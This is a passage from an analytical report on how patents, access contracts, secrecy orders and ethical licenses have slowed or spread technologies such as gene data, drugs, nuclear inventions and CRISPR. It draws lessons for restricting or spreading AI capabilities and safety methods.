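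Williams made two further comparisons that avoid the problem of unequal genes. The first followed the same genes over time. While Celera alone held a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it each year, a large drop given an average of 0.24 papers per gene per year. Output rose in the first year after the public project released the gene and stayed higher. There was no burst of papers to suggest that scientists had been holding back finished work until the terms lapsed.

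She then looked only at Celera genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced. The 2003 genes caught up in the number of papers published each year. They stayed behind in accumulated knowledge, measured by whether scientists had linked the gene to a trait or disease, through the end of the data in 2009. The gap was consistent with scientists losing one year of progress, and never making it up, for each extra year a gene spent under Celera's terms.

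Over all three comparisons, Williams puts the loss in later research and product development at 20 to 30%. The main weakness of this estimate is that scientists may have moved to other genes. If laboratories that avoided Celera genes did equally good work on public ones, the total loss to science was smaller, possibly close to zero. The estimate also leaves out what Celera contributed by competing with the public project, which moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera's launch. Williams therefore doesn't conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. She suggests that a government could have paid the company a lump sum and released the data, which is close to the remedy Arrow proposed for research in general.

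### Gene patents, and why they had less effect

Celera's contracts are easily confused with gene patents, which were the subject of a long legal fight over Myriad Genetics' patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. A few years after her Celera study, Williams studied gene patents with Bhaven Sampat. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) explained that earlier studies had mostly counted citations, an intermediate step, and had suggested that patents might deter 30% or more of later innovation. Sampat and Williams instead measured the later research and commercial investment itself.

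Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences named in thousands of American patent applications to later work on each gene. They found that patented genes had attracted more interest even before they were patented, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would be misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in applications that the patent office refused. They also used the fact that some examiners approve a larger share of applications than others. Whether an application goes to a lenient or a strict examiner has little to do with how promising the gene is, so any difference in later research between the two groups reflects the effect of patents.

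Both methods showed that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research or investment. An average can hide a few cases like Myriad's, in which the owner enforced its patents aggressively against testing laboratories. The examiner comparison also applies mainly to borderline applications, which a strict examiner would refuse and a lenient one would grant. Neither comparison could detect any harm that gene patenting did to the whole field, including to research on genes whose applications failed.

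Celera's contracts lasted at most two years but reduced research on the genes they covered, while 20-year gene patents apparently didn't. The most likely reason is that Celera controlled access to its sequences and patent holders didn't. A patent application has to describe the gene, and most of the sequences were also in public databases, so scientists could find a sequence, use it and publish without contacting the patent holder or even knowing there was one. To see Celera's data, scientists first had to accept an agreement, so they couldn't overlook its terms. Some didn't know what the terms meant. One told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students.

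Companies faced harder problems. Celera usually negotiated commercial licenses only after the customer had paid for the research, which is the problem Scotchmer had described. To get a license, the customer also had to tell Celera what it wanted to make, and Celera was developing its own products. Patent owners can cause both problems too, so these alone don't explain the difference.

A hosted AI model is much closer to Celera's database than to a gene patent. Users accept terms of service before they see anything, and the terms can restrict what they do with the results. The provider can see what customers are working on and may compete with them. It has tighter control than Celera in one respect, because Celera's customers could view the sequences, while users of a hosted model see its answers but not its weights. A public project ended Celera's control by producing the same data. The equivalent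 in AI would be a rival model or an open-weight release with similar abilities.

If the comparison holds, a company that keeps a model behind terms of service can slow follow-on work in a way that a patent on the model's architecture probably could not. That is useful where the follow-on work would be dangerous, and an owner can write conditions into the access agreement to restrict it, as the Broad Institute has done in its licenses for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But Celera's terms seem to have deterred even academics they allowed to use the data, and vague restrictions on AI models could also deter outside safety researchers.

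### Patents that courts struck down

Studies of genes and mice are a narrow base for conclusions about software. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, a 2015 study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, covers patents in every field. It uses about 1,350 Federal Circuit decisions from 1983 to 2008 to test whether later inventors built more on a patent after the court invalidated it. Patents that courts invalidate differ from those they uphold, so a direct comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of invalidation. But the court assigns its three-judge panels at random, and some judges are more likely than others to invalidate patents. Galasso and Schankerman therefore compared patents assigned to judges more likely to invalidate them with patents assigned to judges less likely to.

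Invalidating a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The effect appeared in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from small companies that started building on large companies' patents after those patents were invalidated. A likely explanation is that an electronics product may need many overlapping patents, and a small firm has little to offer a large one in exchange for a license.

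This is the best evidence in this section that patents could slow follow-on work in AI, a computing field in which many small companies build on technology owned by a few large ones. But patents that reach an appeals court are unusually valuable and contested, so the result may not hold for the typical patent, which is never litigated. Citations in later patents also miss unpatented work, which in AI includes most of what academics publish and much open-source software.

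The finding also helps explain the gene patent result. Galasso and Schankerman found no blocking effect in drugs either, and drug companies are used to negotiating over single, clearly defined molecules.

### Getting medicines to patients

Research use is only one kind of diffusion. A safety method helps only when developers put it into their products, and the closest medical comparison is the launch of a new drug. There is evidence that patents sometimes speed up drug launches.

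In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman studied when 642 new drugs went on sale in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Some of these countries had no patents on drug products for part of the period, and others offered long patent terms. Drugs arrived sooner in countries with longer and broader patent protection, and later in countries that regulated prices. Moving from no product patents to a long patent term cut the delay before a drug went on sale by roughly half.

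The reason is that launching a drug costs money even after it has been invented. A company has to get approval from each country's regulator, set up distribution and persuade doctors to prescribe the drug. If competitors can copy it as soon as it goes on sale, the company may decide not to launch it. The study's main weakness is that countries often grow richer, open up to trade or change in other ways while they strengthen their patent laws, and statistical controls can't fully account for these changes. A launch also doesn't guarantee access, because the price may be more than most patients can afford.

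The Medicines Patent Pool, a United Nations-backed organization founded in 2010, tries to lower drug prices by negotiating patent licenses with drug companies and passing them on to generic manufacturers that sell in poorer countries. It began with HIV drugs and later added drugs for hepatitis C and tuberculosis. Unlike the Eco-Patent Commons, which only listed environmental patents that anyone could use, the pool arranges licenses with specific manufacturers.

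Galasso and Schankerman studied the effects of the Medicines Patent Pool by comparing drugs and countries before and after a patent entered the pool with cases that stayed outside. Licensing to generic companies rose quickly and substantially, but the number of drugs those companies then put on sale rose much less. Galasso and Schankerman attribute this to the pool's bundling of countries, which gives a manufacturer a license for dozens of countries and lets it enter only the ones that look profitable. Using data on drug purchases, the economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that the pool raised the share of generic drugs by about seven percentage points in the countries it covered. She also found more clinical trials and new products afterward, from companies both inside and outside the pool, so there was no sign that the pool had discouraged research.

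Companies choose which drugs to put into the pool, and they may choose the ones on which they expect to lose least, such as drugs with little market in rich countries. Both studies are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an invention whose owner didn't want to share it.

A government can impose a compulsory license, which lets others use a patent without the owner's consent. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied the largest example in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012). During the First World War, the United States confiscated German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act and licensed many chemical ones to American companies. Using nearly 130,000 chemical patents, they compared narrow fields of chemistry in which Americans received these licenses with neighboring fields in which they didn't. Invention by Americans rose by about 20% in the licensed fields.

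That increase took years to become large and was strongest in the 1930s, probably because a license removed the legal barrier without supplying the know-how, and American chemists had to learn the processes by working with them. The main weakness of this evidence is that the war also cut off German imports and brought in tariffs that helped American chemical companies. These changes affected neighboring fields too, but the fields the government licensed may have been those where demand was growing fastest.

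Moser, working with Joerg Baten and Nicola Bianchi, later found that German companies invented about 28% more in the affected fields after the Germans lost their patents, perhaps because they now faced more competition. This is weak support for routine compulsory licensing, however, because a single wartime confiscation doesn't threaten future inventors the way a standing policy would.

### What carries over to AI

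The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that control of access matters more than the legal right to exclude. The surveys support it, as do the comparisons of Cre-lox mice with OncoMice and of Celera's contracts with gene patents, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to biology. If it holds for AI, keeping model weights private will limit the spread of a dangerous capability more than any patent on the training method. Publishing a safety method with working code will also do more for its adoption than a patent pledge, which is a promise not to enforce a patent.

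The first big difference is the length of product cycles. A drug patent is worth having because people still take the drug 15 years after the company files for it. An AI method may be obsolete long before that, and patents take years to obtain. The DeepMind application in *Ex parte Desjardins* was still before the patent office more than six years after the first filing. By then, most developers who wanted the method could have used it or moved on to another. Patents therefore slow the spread of AI methods less than they slow the spread of drugs, and they reward inventors less. A contract, by contrast, takes effect on the day someone accepts it. Celera's contract terms had lasting effects after only one or two years, and two years is a much larger part of the useful life of an AI technique than of a gene sequence.

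AI also differs from laboratory mice in how hard it is to reproduce. A laboratory that couldn't get a Cre-lox mouse needed at least 18 months to make one, so DuPont's refusal was a serious obstacle. A programmer can write new code for a published AI method in days. Anyone can copy released weights for almost nothing, but training a large model from scratch costs far more than breeding a mouse. Restrictions on access will therefore probably be very effective before a developer releases a model's weights and have almost no effect afterward.

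The most important difference between drugs and safety methods is regulatory approval. A drug company can't sell anywhere without telling a regulator what is in the product, so a patent owner can see who is infringing and a body like the Medicines Patent Pool can see who is supplying which country. No agency has to approve a training method before a developer uses it, which makes patents harder to enforce in AI, as the first section described, and also weakens the argument from drug launches. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman found that patents sped up diffusion where the seller had to spend heavily in every new market before earning anything. That might also be true of a safety method that needs costly adaptation to each customer's model, but it isn't true of one that consists of a paper and some code, where a royalty would mostly reduce use.

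These studies all counted people who publish papers, apply for patents or sell approved products, and a court can reach most of them. The 20 to 30% drop that Williams found does not measure how much the same terms would slow users whom courts cannot reach.

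## Government secrecy orders and the effect of publishing patents

The American government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret even when the government doesn't own it, unlike DuPont and Celera, which restricted access to things they controlled. These orders are the patent system's main tool for stopping dangerous techniques from spreading. They also help economists measure how much later inventors learn from published patents, because each order temporarily keeps an application from the public.

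### How an order works

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, staff at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen new applications and send the sensitive ones to an interested agency, usually a military one. If the agency's head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then cannot legally reveal the invention, and the USPTO neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years. Orders last one year, but an agency can renew them indefinitely.

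USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists three types of secrecy order. The mildest allows wide use of the technical details, including patent filings in certain foreign countries, but blocks disclosures that would amount to illegal exports. A stricter type puts the application under the rules for classified material. The third, a general order, covers whatever the other two don't.

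Private inventors who took no government money can also receive an order, and they have little way to predict one because the list of sensitive subjects is classified. The latest list available to the public in full dates from 1971. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026), that list covered chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

An inventor can petition for release from a secrecy order, but the patent office expects only about five such petitions a year. Inventors can also sue for compensation, but in 1980 a congressional committee called this right "more illusory than real". In one case listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000.

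The latest official count is 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The table uses the patent office's figures, as reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
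| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The fiscal 2025 figures come from two less reliable sources, a web page called *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* and a video called *Your patent sucks*. Both report 6,543 secrecy orders in effect. The web page also reports 102 new orders and 30 lifted, and the video reports 18 new orders on private inventors.

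Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for. The number of new orders almost tripled in 2024, and the Navy and the Air Force requested nearly four-fifths of them. The figures aren't broken down by technology, so outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed to the rise.

### Secret inventions in the Second World War

The government used secrecy orders most heavily during the Second World War, and the abrupt end of that program makes it a natural experiment. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) reconstructs the program from agency records. Congress authorized the orders in July 1940. Patent examiners forwarded any application that bore on national defense to a special office, where staff from four war agencies reviewed it. One agency's recommendation was enough to make an invention secret, but lifting an order early required all four to agree. That took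 two to six months, and reviewers tended to be cautious and leave orders in place.

The patent office issued about 11,200 orders, on inventions as varied as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. That was roughly one for every 25 patent applications, compared with about one for every 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Most of the wartime orders ended together on November 30, 1945. Orders peaked in 1943 and 1944, and an inventor who received one then and had to wait for that date kept the invention secret for between one and three years.

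Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. The effect was strongest among firms that took no part in the government's war research, probably because they had no military customer for a product they couldn't sell to anyone else. Large firms were less affected.

Later patents were also less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time. Gross attributes this to a lack of early follow-on work, since outsiders couldn't build on the idea in its first years and later inventors therefore had less to build on. Williams found something similar for Celera's genes, which had not caught up by the end of her data. The orders also blocked commercial use, although the evidence for this comes from a case study of one firm, DuPont.

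Gross then tested whether the orders had kept the technology secret. He identified new terms in the titles of secret patents and tracked when they appeared in other patents and in the wider literature. These terms rarely appeared in either until after the war. The orders therefore kept inventions out of print, but this is weaker evidence that the enemy didn't learn of them, because counting printed words can't detect espionage or what foreign engineers worked out for themselves.

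The study's main difficulty is that the agencies chose inventions for their military value. Demand for some of them must have fallen in 1945 anyway, which could explain part of the drop in later work. Comparing long orders with short ones helps because the agencies had judged all of these inventions sensitive. Most orders also ended on the same day, so their length depended largely on when the inventor had filed.

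### How much people learn from published patents

A secrecy order withholds the patent, blocks most sales and bars the inventor from disclosing the invention, all at the same time. The wartime results can't separate these effects, so they don't show how much of the loss to later inventors came from being unable to read the patent.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, examined orders under the 1951 Act by matching inventions that had been under an order with similar ones that hadn't. They found much less follow-on invention after those kept secret, whether they counted citations in later patents or measured how closely the text of later patents resembled the original. They interpret this as a sign that patents help spread knowledge. The effect of the patent document alone is probably smaller than they found, because an order also stops the inventor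 from publishing a paper or giving a talk. Researchers can also study only the inventions that the government eventually released, which may not be typical.

Patent libraries are a cleaner test, since they changed only how easily people could read patents. Before the internet, reading a patent often meant traveling to a library that held copies, and the patent office expanded its network of these libraries after 1975. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared areas that gained a library with similar areas that didn't. Local patenting rose by 8 to 20% after a library opened. Inventors there also took up more ideas from outside their region. The effect was strongest in technologies whose patents are more informative, as one would expect if people were learning from the patents. In a 2018 version of the paper, Furman and colleagues reported that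 the increase disappeared once the internet arrived.

The third piece of evidence comes from the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999. Before the Act, the patent office kept an application confidential until it granted the patent. The Act made most applications public about a year and a half sooner. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents under the new rule with "twin" patents in Europe, where the rule didn't apply. The American patents received more citations, and sooner. Patents in distant but related areas grew more alike, while very similar patents grew less alike, probably because inventors borrowed ideas from further away and avoided what their rivals had already filed. The study also found that research spending rose by 4% at firms exposed to waits for a patent grant that were one standard deviation longer, for which early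 publication made the most difference.

All three studies therefore suggest that publishing patents spreads knowledge. That is good when the patent covers a safety method, but publication also reaches people looking for dangerous techniques. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

The effect is probably smaller for AI in both directions. Gross cites legal scholars who doubt that people learn much from patents, since much of the information is available elsewhere, inventors have reasons to avoid reading other people's patents, and lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible. The library result fits this doubt, because the extra copies stopped mattering once people had another way to read the patents. AI researchers already learn from papers and code that anyone can download, so they learn much from a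 patent only when its inventor would otherwise have disclosed nothing.

### Atomic energy patents

The government went well beyond secrecy orders with nuclear weapons. During the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, it secretly tried to acquire a monopoly on the patents for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy (Wellerstein, 2008, *Patenting the Bomb*). Everyone who worked on the project had to assign their rights to their government. The project filed its applications under a little-known law that let the patent office stamp them secret and leave them unexamined in a vault, according to a radio story carried by WVIA (2008).

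The law professor Randal Picker (2014), following Wellerstein, concludes that the US government sought secret patents on the Manhattan Project's inventions mainly to control the field after the war, even though nobody else was allowed to enter it at the time. He notes that an enemy willing to attack the United States would hardly have respected its patents. Officials worried that scientists who owned patents might use them to dictate how the government used their inventions, and the physicist Leo Szilard had already fought the project over payment for his. They also feared that someone abroad might patent an important technique first.

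After World War II, Congress banned patents on much of nuclear technology, partly to ease worries about rogue scientists, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ruled out patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It also revoked existing patents on such inventions and promised to compensate their owners. In 1954, Congress narrowed the ban to weapons, which opened nuclear power to private patents. An engineer can now patent a better reactor component, but the published patent can't include restricted weapons information, which is classified from the moment anyone creates it.

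Unlike the Invention Secrecy Act, the 1954 Act also requires inventors to report some inventions they have not tried to patent. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they have already described it in a patent application.

### Whether secrecy orders could reach AI

The Invention Secrecy Act doesn't exempt software. If a company applied for a patent on a way of training models to find security flaws, a military agency could request a secrecy order, and the patent office would have to issue it. The order would keep the application from the public, but it would do little to stop the technique from spreading.

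The biggest gap is that an agency can act only on applications it sees. AI companies have good reasons to keep their most valuable methods out of the patent system, and model weights probably can't be patented at all. An order also leaves the inventor free to use the invention in-house. This is of little use to a radio manufacturer, whose customers can take the product apart, but an AI company could probably keep using a training method covered by an order in a hosted model, because its customers never see how the company trained it.

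Orders can also come too late, because American law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing an invention. If a laboratory posts a paper and files its application a month later, an order cannot undo the disclosure. Nestor argues that changes in 2013, which widened the exceptions for earlier disclosures, especially those made abroad, have made secrecy orders less effective. An order does not bind a foreign laboratory that discovers the same method independently.

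Using secrecy orders more aggressively would probably widen the gap. At a meeting in August 1945, officials who ran the wartime program worried that a permanent version would lead inventors to keep their work secret. AI companies already rely on secrecy, so they could avoid such a program more easily than wartime manufacturers could. The public would then learn less about AI techniques, including safety methods. Some safety methods could also be put under secrecy orders, because a test of whether a model can help make weapons has to describe what that help looks like.

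Secrecy orders also raise a constitutional problem. Nestor argues that an order on a private inventor may be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Few private inventors have received orders and fewer have gone to court, so judges have hardly considered the question. A large AI company would have the money and the motive to challenge an order in court.

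In 2012, at the direction of Congress, the patent office asked whether it should also keep applications secret to protect "economic security", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"* reported. The change could have covered commercial AI with no military use. Industry groups objected that it would deprive inventors of technical information and push research out of the American patent system. The legal test for a secrecy order is still harm to national security.

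Recent American measures on AI and foreign rivals use tools other than secrecy orders. Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI and China, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would bar American developers from advancing AI capabilities in China. A 2026 House bill would stop organizations on federal security watchlists from receiving or enforcing American patents, according to Esfandiari's *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities* (2026). The bill would not keep anything secret, and it would let American companies use those organizations' patented methods for free.

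The Trump administration has gone further with an AI framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for models. As of October 2026, the administration hadn't published the framework, and Conner says outsiders don't know which models it covers. A licensing system applies to the model itself, so a developer can't avoid it by not filing for a patent.

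## Inventors who used ownership to restrain a technology

A patent owner may leave an invention unused and refuse everyone else permission to use it. Several inventors and research institutions have used this right to restrain technologies they considered dangerous or wrong, without waiting for a government to act. This approach has worked best on companies that wanted a license for some other purpose, and worst on people who could do the work without a license.

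### Szilard's secret patent

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. He imagined that a neutron striking one nucleus would release more neutrons, which would strike others. In 1934 he applied for British patents on this idea and on a way of making radioactive elements with neutrons. In letters to other physicists, Szilard (1936) wrote that he didn't regard the patents as his property. If the idea led to an industrial revolution, he wrote, scientists could use the patents to "exercise some measure of influence over a socially dangerous development". He wanted Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and a few others to decide what to do with them.

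Szilard chose to keep his chain-reaction patent secret. Under the *Patents and Designs Act 1907*, the inventor of an improvement in munitions could assign it to the War Office or the Admiralty, and a promise to keep it secret was binding even if the inventor received no payment. The War Office turned Szilard down in October 1935, and the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. He also offered the government his patent on radioactive elements, but it declined, and the patent office published that patent under his name.

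The Admiralty kept Szilard's patent secret until 1949, but it contained little worth hiding. A detailed analysis on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog finds that the patent doesn't describe a bomb, or really a reactor. Szilard didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and his examples depended on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. An early version named uranium and thorium as candidates, but he removed that claim.

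Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in late 1938 without any help from Szilard's patent. By March 1939 the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft had reported by telegram that uranium gave off more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. Assigning the patent bound Szilard and the British government, but not the laboratories that made these discoveries independently.

After the war, Szilard asked British officials about his rights. Michael Perrin of the Ministry of Supply replied that secrecy was no longer necessary and that the secret patent would be invalid anyway. Perrin (1949) also rejected the main claim of the published patent as "a mere statement of the problem to be solved", because it didn't identify the elements that would work, apart from iodine.

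### An application meant to block human-animal chimeras

In 1997 Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on human-animal chimeras, embryos and animals that contain both human and animal cells. He did not want to make them. He and the activist Jeremy Rifkin expected to gain either way, since a patent would let them block such work for 20 years and a refusal would set a precedent against patenting such creatures.

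On April 1, 1998, the commissioner of patents, Bruce Lehman, announced that his office would never approve Newman's application. *Gods and Monsters* (Dowie, 2004) reports that his staff had barely read it. The office already refused to grant patents on human beings, relying on the constitutional ban on slavery, but it had never had to decide how human an animal must be to be covered by that policy (The Washington Post, 1998). It rejected Newman's claims in June 1999 because, read broadly, they included a human being, according to BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999). It rejected them again in February 2005, the result Newman had hoped for, according to Animal People's *Patent on hybrid human denied* (2005). Congress had by then barred patents on human organisms, and it made the ban permanent in 2011.

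None of this stopped scientists from making chimeras. In 2017 a team led from the Salk Institute in California reported growing pig embryos that contained human cells, and in 2021 scientists working in China reported doing the same with monkey embryos. A granted patent might have let Newman stop the American part of the pig research, because it would have run until late 2017. It could not have stopped the monkey research, which happened later and in another country. The ownership rule Newman won makes chimeras somewhat less profitable but also leaves anyone free to make them.

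### Ethical licenses for gene editing

The Broad Institute, a research center affiliated with MIT and Harvard, licenses its CRISPR patents widely but excludes certain uses. Editas Medicine, which has an exclusive license for human therapies, agreed not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm, and not to modify animal cells to create organs for transplanting into people. Monsanto's 2016 license for agriculture excludes commercial tobacco research, seeds engineered to grow into sterile plants, and gene drives, which force an altered gene through a wild population.

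*Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, by the Broad Institute's chief business officer, Issi Rozen, gives the reasons for the bans in the institute's CRISPR licenses. A gene drive could disrupt ecosystems, sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year, and smoking is extremely harmful. The bans are fairly narrow and allow, for instance, work on naturally sterile plants and the use of tobacco plants to manufacture other products.

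Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) argue in *The rise of the ethical license* that more patent owners should use licenses to restrict how their inventions are used. A single owner can act without the consensus that a law requires, and can fit the terms to each licensee. Courts will enforce license terms, but not most professional guidelines. The restrictions also give governments time to write their own rules, and end when the patent expires. Guerrini and colleagues also see obstacles. A restricted license is worth less, so an owner with a lot of money at stake may not want one. Owners must make ethical judgments on behalf of people they may know little about, and rival owners could set contradictory terms or profit from uses that others forbid.

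The rival owners of CRISPR patents set largely similar restrictions. The University of California, which has fought the Broad for years over who invented the tool, licensed its rights through Caribou Biosciences. A standard research license from Caribou also excludes gene drives and editing of human embryos. When the agricultural company Pioneer later agreed to license its own CRISPR rights jointly with the Broad, the license kept all three agricultural bans, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*.

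The companies that signed these licenses may have given up very little. Nobody had commercially deployed sterile seeds when Monsanto signed, as Scientific American reported, and an international convention had recommended against developing them. The bans didn't interfere with Monsanto's goal of breeding better crops. It is therefore hard to tell whether they prevented anything or only covered things the companies had already decided not to do.

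In November 2018, Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) relayed reports that Chinese scientists had edited the DNA of twin girls to make them more resistant to HIV. The scientist in charge, He Jiankui, had no license from the Broad, and Sherkow explains in *Patent protection for CRISPR* (2017) that China's patent office had sided with the Broad's rivals. Those rivals also opposed embryo editing, but they could not have sued over an experiment they didn't know about. A Chinese court convicted He of the crime of practicing medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the children were born.

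Ethical licenses also depend on the owner's continued goodwill. The Broad's main patents run into the early 2030s, but it could drop its restrictions at any time. In *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) warn lawmakers about this kind of reversal and note that the public has no say in what an owner forbids. They also describe a law that lets the American government use any patented invention without the owner's permission, as long as it pays compensation. An inventor therefore can't use a patent to keep a technology from the American military.

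A foundation at the University of Wisconsin put conditions on its licenses for human embryonic stem cells while Congress was debating whether to fund the research. Many researchers saw the conditions as religiously motivated and an obstacle to science. The BioBricks Foundation, which works on standard parts for engineering living cells, used a contract that forbids harmful or unsafe uses instead of relying on patents. Sherkow questions whether a court would enforce that contract.

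### Esvelt's plan for gene drives

The Broad's exclusions mostly affect companies. Academics get its tools free, and Rozen (2017) counted more than 2,000 institutions in 59 countries that had received them. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped develop CRISPR gene drives, worried about university laboratories, where an engineered insect might escape.

In 2016 Kevin Esvelt proposed using patents to make scientists disclose their plans before starting any gene-drive experiment, and to make them follow safety procedures that he and others had agreed on the year before. He was a named inventor on Harvard's application for a gene-drive patent, and he was asking lawyers at Harvard and MIT whether the universities could use their basic CRISPR patents to enforce his terms. According to MIT Technology Review's *Stop "Gene Spills" Before They Happen* (2016), the law professor Jacob Sherkow considered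 the plan legal but thought that Esvelt might have to sue, since academics were used to ignoring patents.

Esvelt worked out his gene drive on paper in 2014. A few months later, a California laboratory that had independently reached the same idea used it to turn black fruit flies yellow, with safety controls that fell short of his standards. He couldn't use his patent application to stop them, because an owner generally can't sue until the patent office grants the patent.

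Esvelt later put more emphasis on keeping companies from controlling the technology. In a 2018 essay, Esvelt cited a finding that support for a biotechnology drops by more than 20% when people learn that a for-profit company developed it. Esvelt (2021) described gene drives as entirely nonprofit and said that intellectual property could keep them that way. Patents may have helped do so, but the Broad's ban was also in force, and a gene that spreads by itself probably offers a company few repeat sales.

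### The safety condition on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California developed recombinant DNA, a way of joining DNA from different sources and copying it in bacteria. The technique became the basis of the biotechnology industry. A Stanford memo by Reimers (1976) records that two federal agencies and the American Cancer Society had paid for the research and agreed to let Stanford pursue a patent and license it.

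Many scientists feared that engineered bacteria might escape and cause disease. NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976, but only institutions that took its money had to follow them. In 1978 NIH decided that universities could go on licensing recombinant DNA inventions made with its funds if they required licensees to meet the guidelines' containment standards. On paper, then, the Cohen-Boyer licenses extended a government safety standard to companies that no law required to follow it.

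Many companies took the license because it was cheap. Stanford offered every company the same terms, $10,000 a year plus modest royalties, and 73 had signed by the end of 1981. Several hundred eventually did. Requiring licensees to follow the NIH guidelines probably changed little in practice, since companies had been following them voluntarily and NIH had already relaxed them by 1981. Stanford also couldn't enforce the requirement in most other countries, because Cohen and Boyer had published their work before Stanford applied for a patent, which ruled out patents there. The American patents expired in 1997.

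The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway offered free licenses for an encryption method but excluded military software. Stanford's condition is the more useful precedent for AI safety because a public body wrote the standard, so the university didn't have to judge the risks itself. But companies accepted it because they wanted the technique and the terms cost them almost nothing. Stricter terms might have led some of them to fight the patent, and fewer would have signed at a higher price.

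### Patents as a brake on AI

One proposal is for a philanthropist to buy existing patents on techniques that make AI models more capable, or pay for new ones, and refuse to license them, much as Newman hoped to use a patent to restrain work on chimeras. The law doesn't require patent owners to use their inventions, which gives this approach an advantage over buying drilling rights to leave oil in the ground. An American environmentalist once tried that, and the government canceled the lease.

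The patent holders could avoid advancing the technology themselves by filing on untested ideas and waiting for someone else to make one work, since American law doesn't require a working prototype. But this approach weakened Szilard's patents, because he claimed a result without knowing how to achieve it. An AI patent that covers only a goal would probably fail for the same reason, or as an abstract idea under the *Recentive* ruling. A patent that explains the method well enough to be valid would disclose it to its readers.

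The most serious problem is that owners can't easily detect when someone infringes a patent on a training method, whereas regulators and farmers receive Monsanto's seeds and can test them. Engineers with software patents who have discussed the proposal expect little from it for this reason. They add that a developer can often escape a patent by changing the learning method slightly. CRISPR researchers have similarly moved beyond the original enzyme to variants, many of them covered by other people's patents.

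Winning a lawsuit might not stop the developer either. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, judges no longer automatically order infringers to stop, and they often award only money to owners who don't sell a product. An owner who wanted to block the technology would then be paid while the developer kept using it. A supporter of using patents to restrain AI estimated that the project would need hundreds of millions of dollars before AI companies took it seriously.

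The plan could also make things worse. Large technology companies defend themselves against patent suits by building up their own patents, which they can trade for licenses. An AI company that felt threatened might start patenting methods it now keeps secret, and the published patents would spread those methods. This argument persuaded at least one supporter to abandon the plan for AI. It is speculative, because companies could also respond by hiding more, but either response would undermine the plan.

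Patent expiry and research exemptions weaken an owner's power to restrain an AI method less than they seem to. Patents usually expire long after the method has gone out of date. Many countries allow experiments on a patented invention, but American courts have left almost no such exemption, and a company training a model to sell would have trouble using one anywhere. The exemptions would mainly protect academics, whom owners are least likely to sue.

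National borders are a more serious limit, because a patent holder would need patents in every country with a capable laboratory, and courts willing to enforce them. If only American and European courts enforced them, the plan would slow developers there and help their competitors elsewhere.

### Licenses that spread

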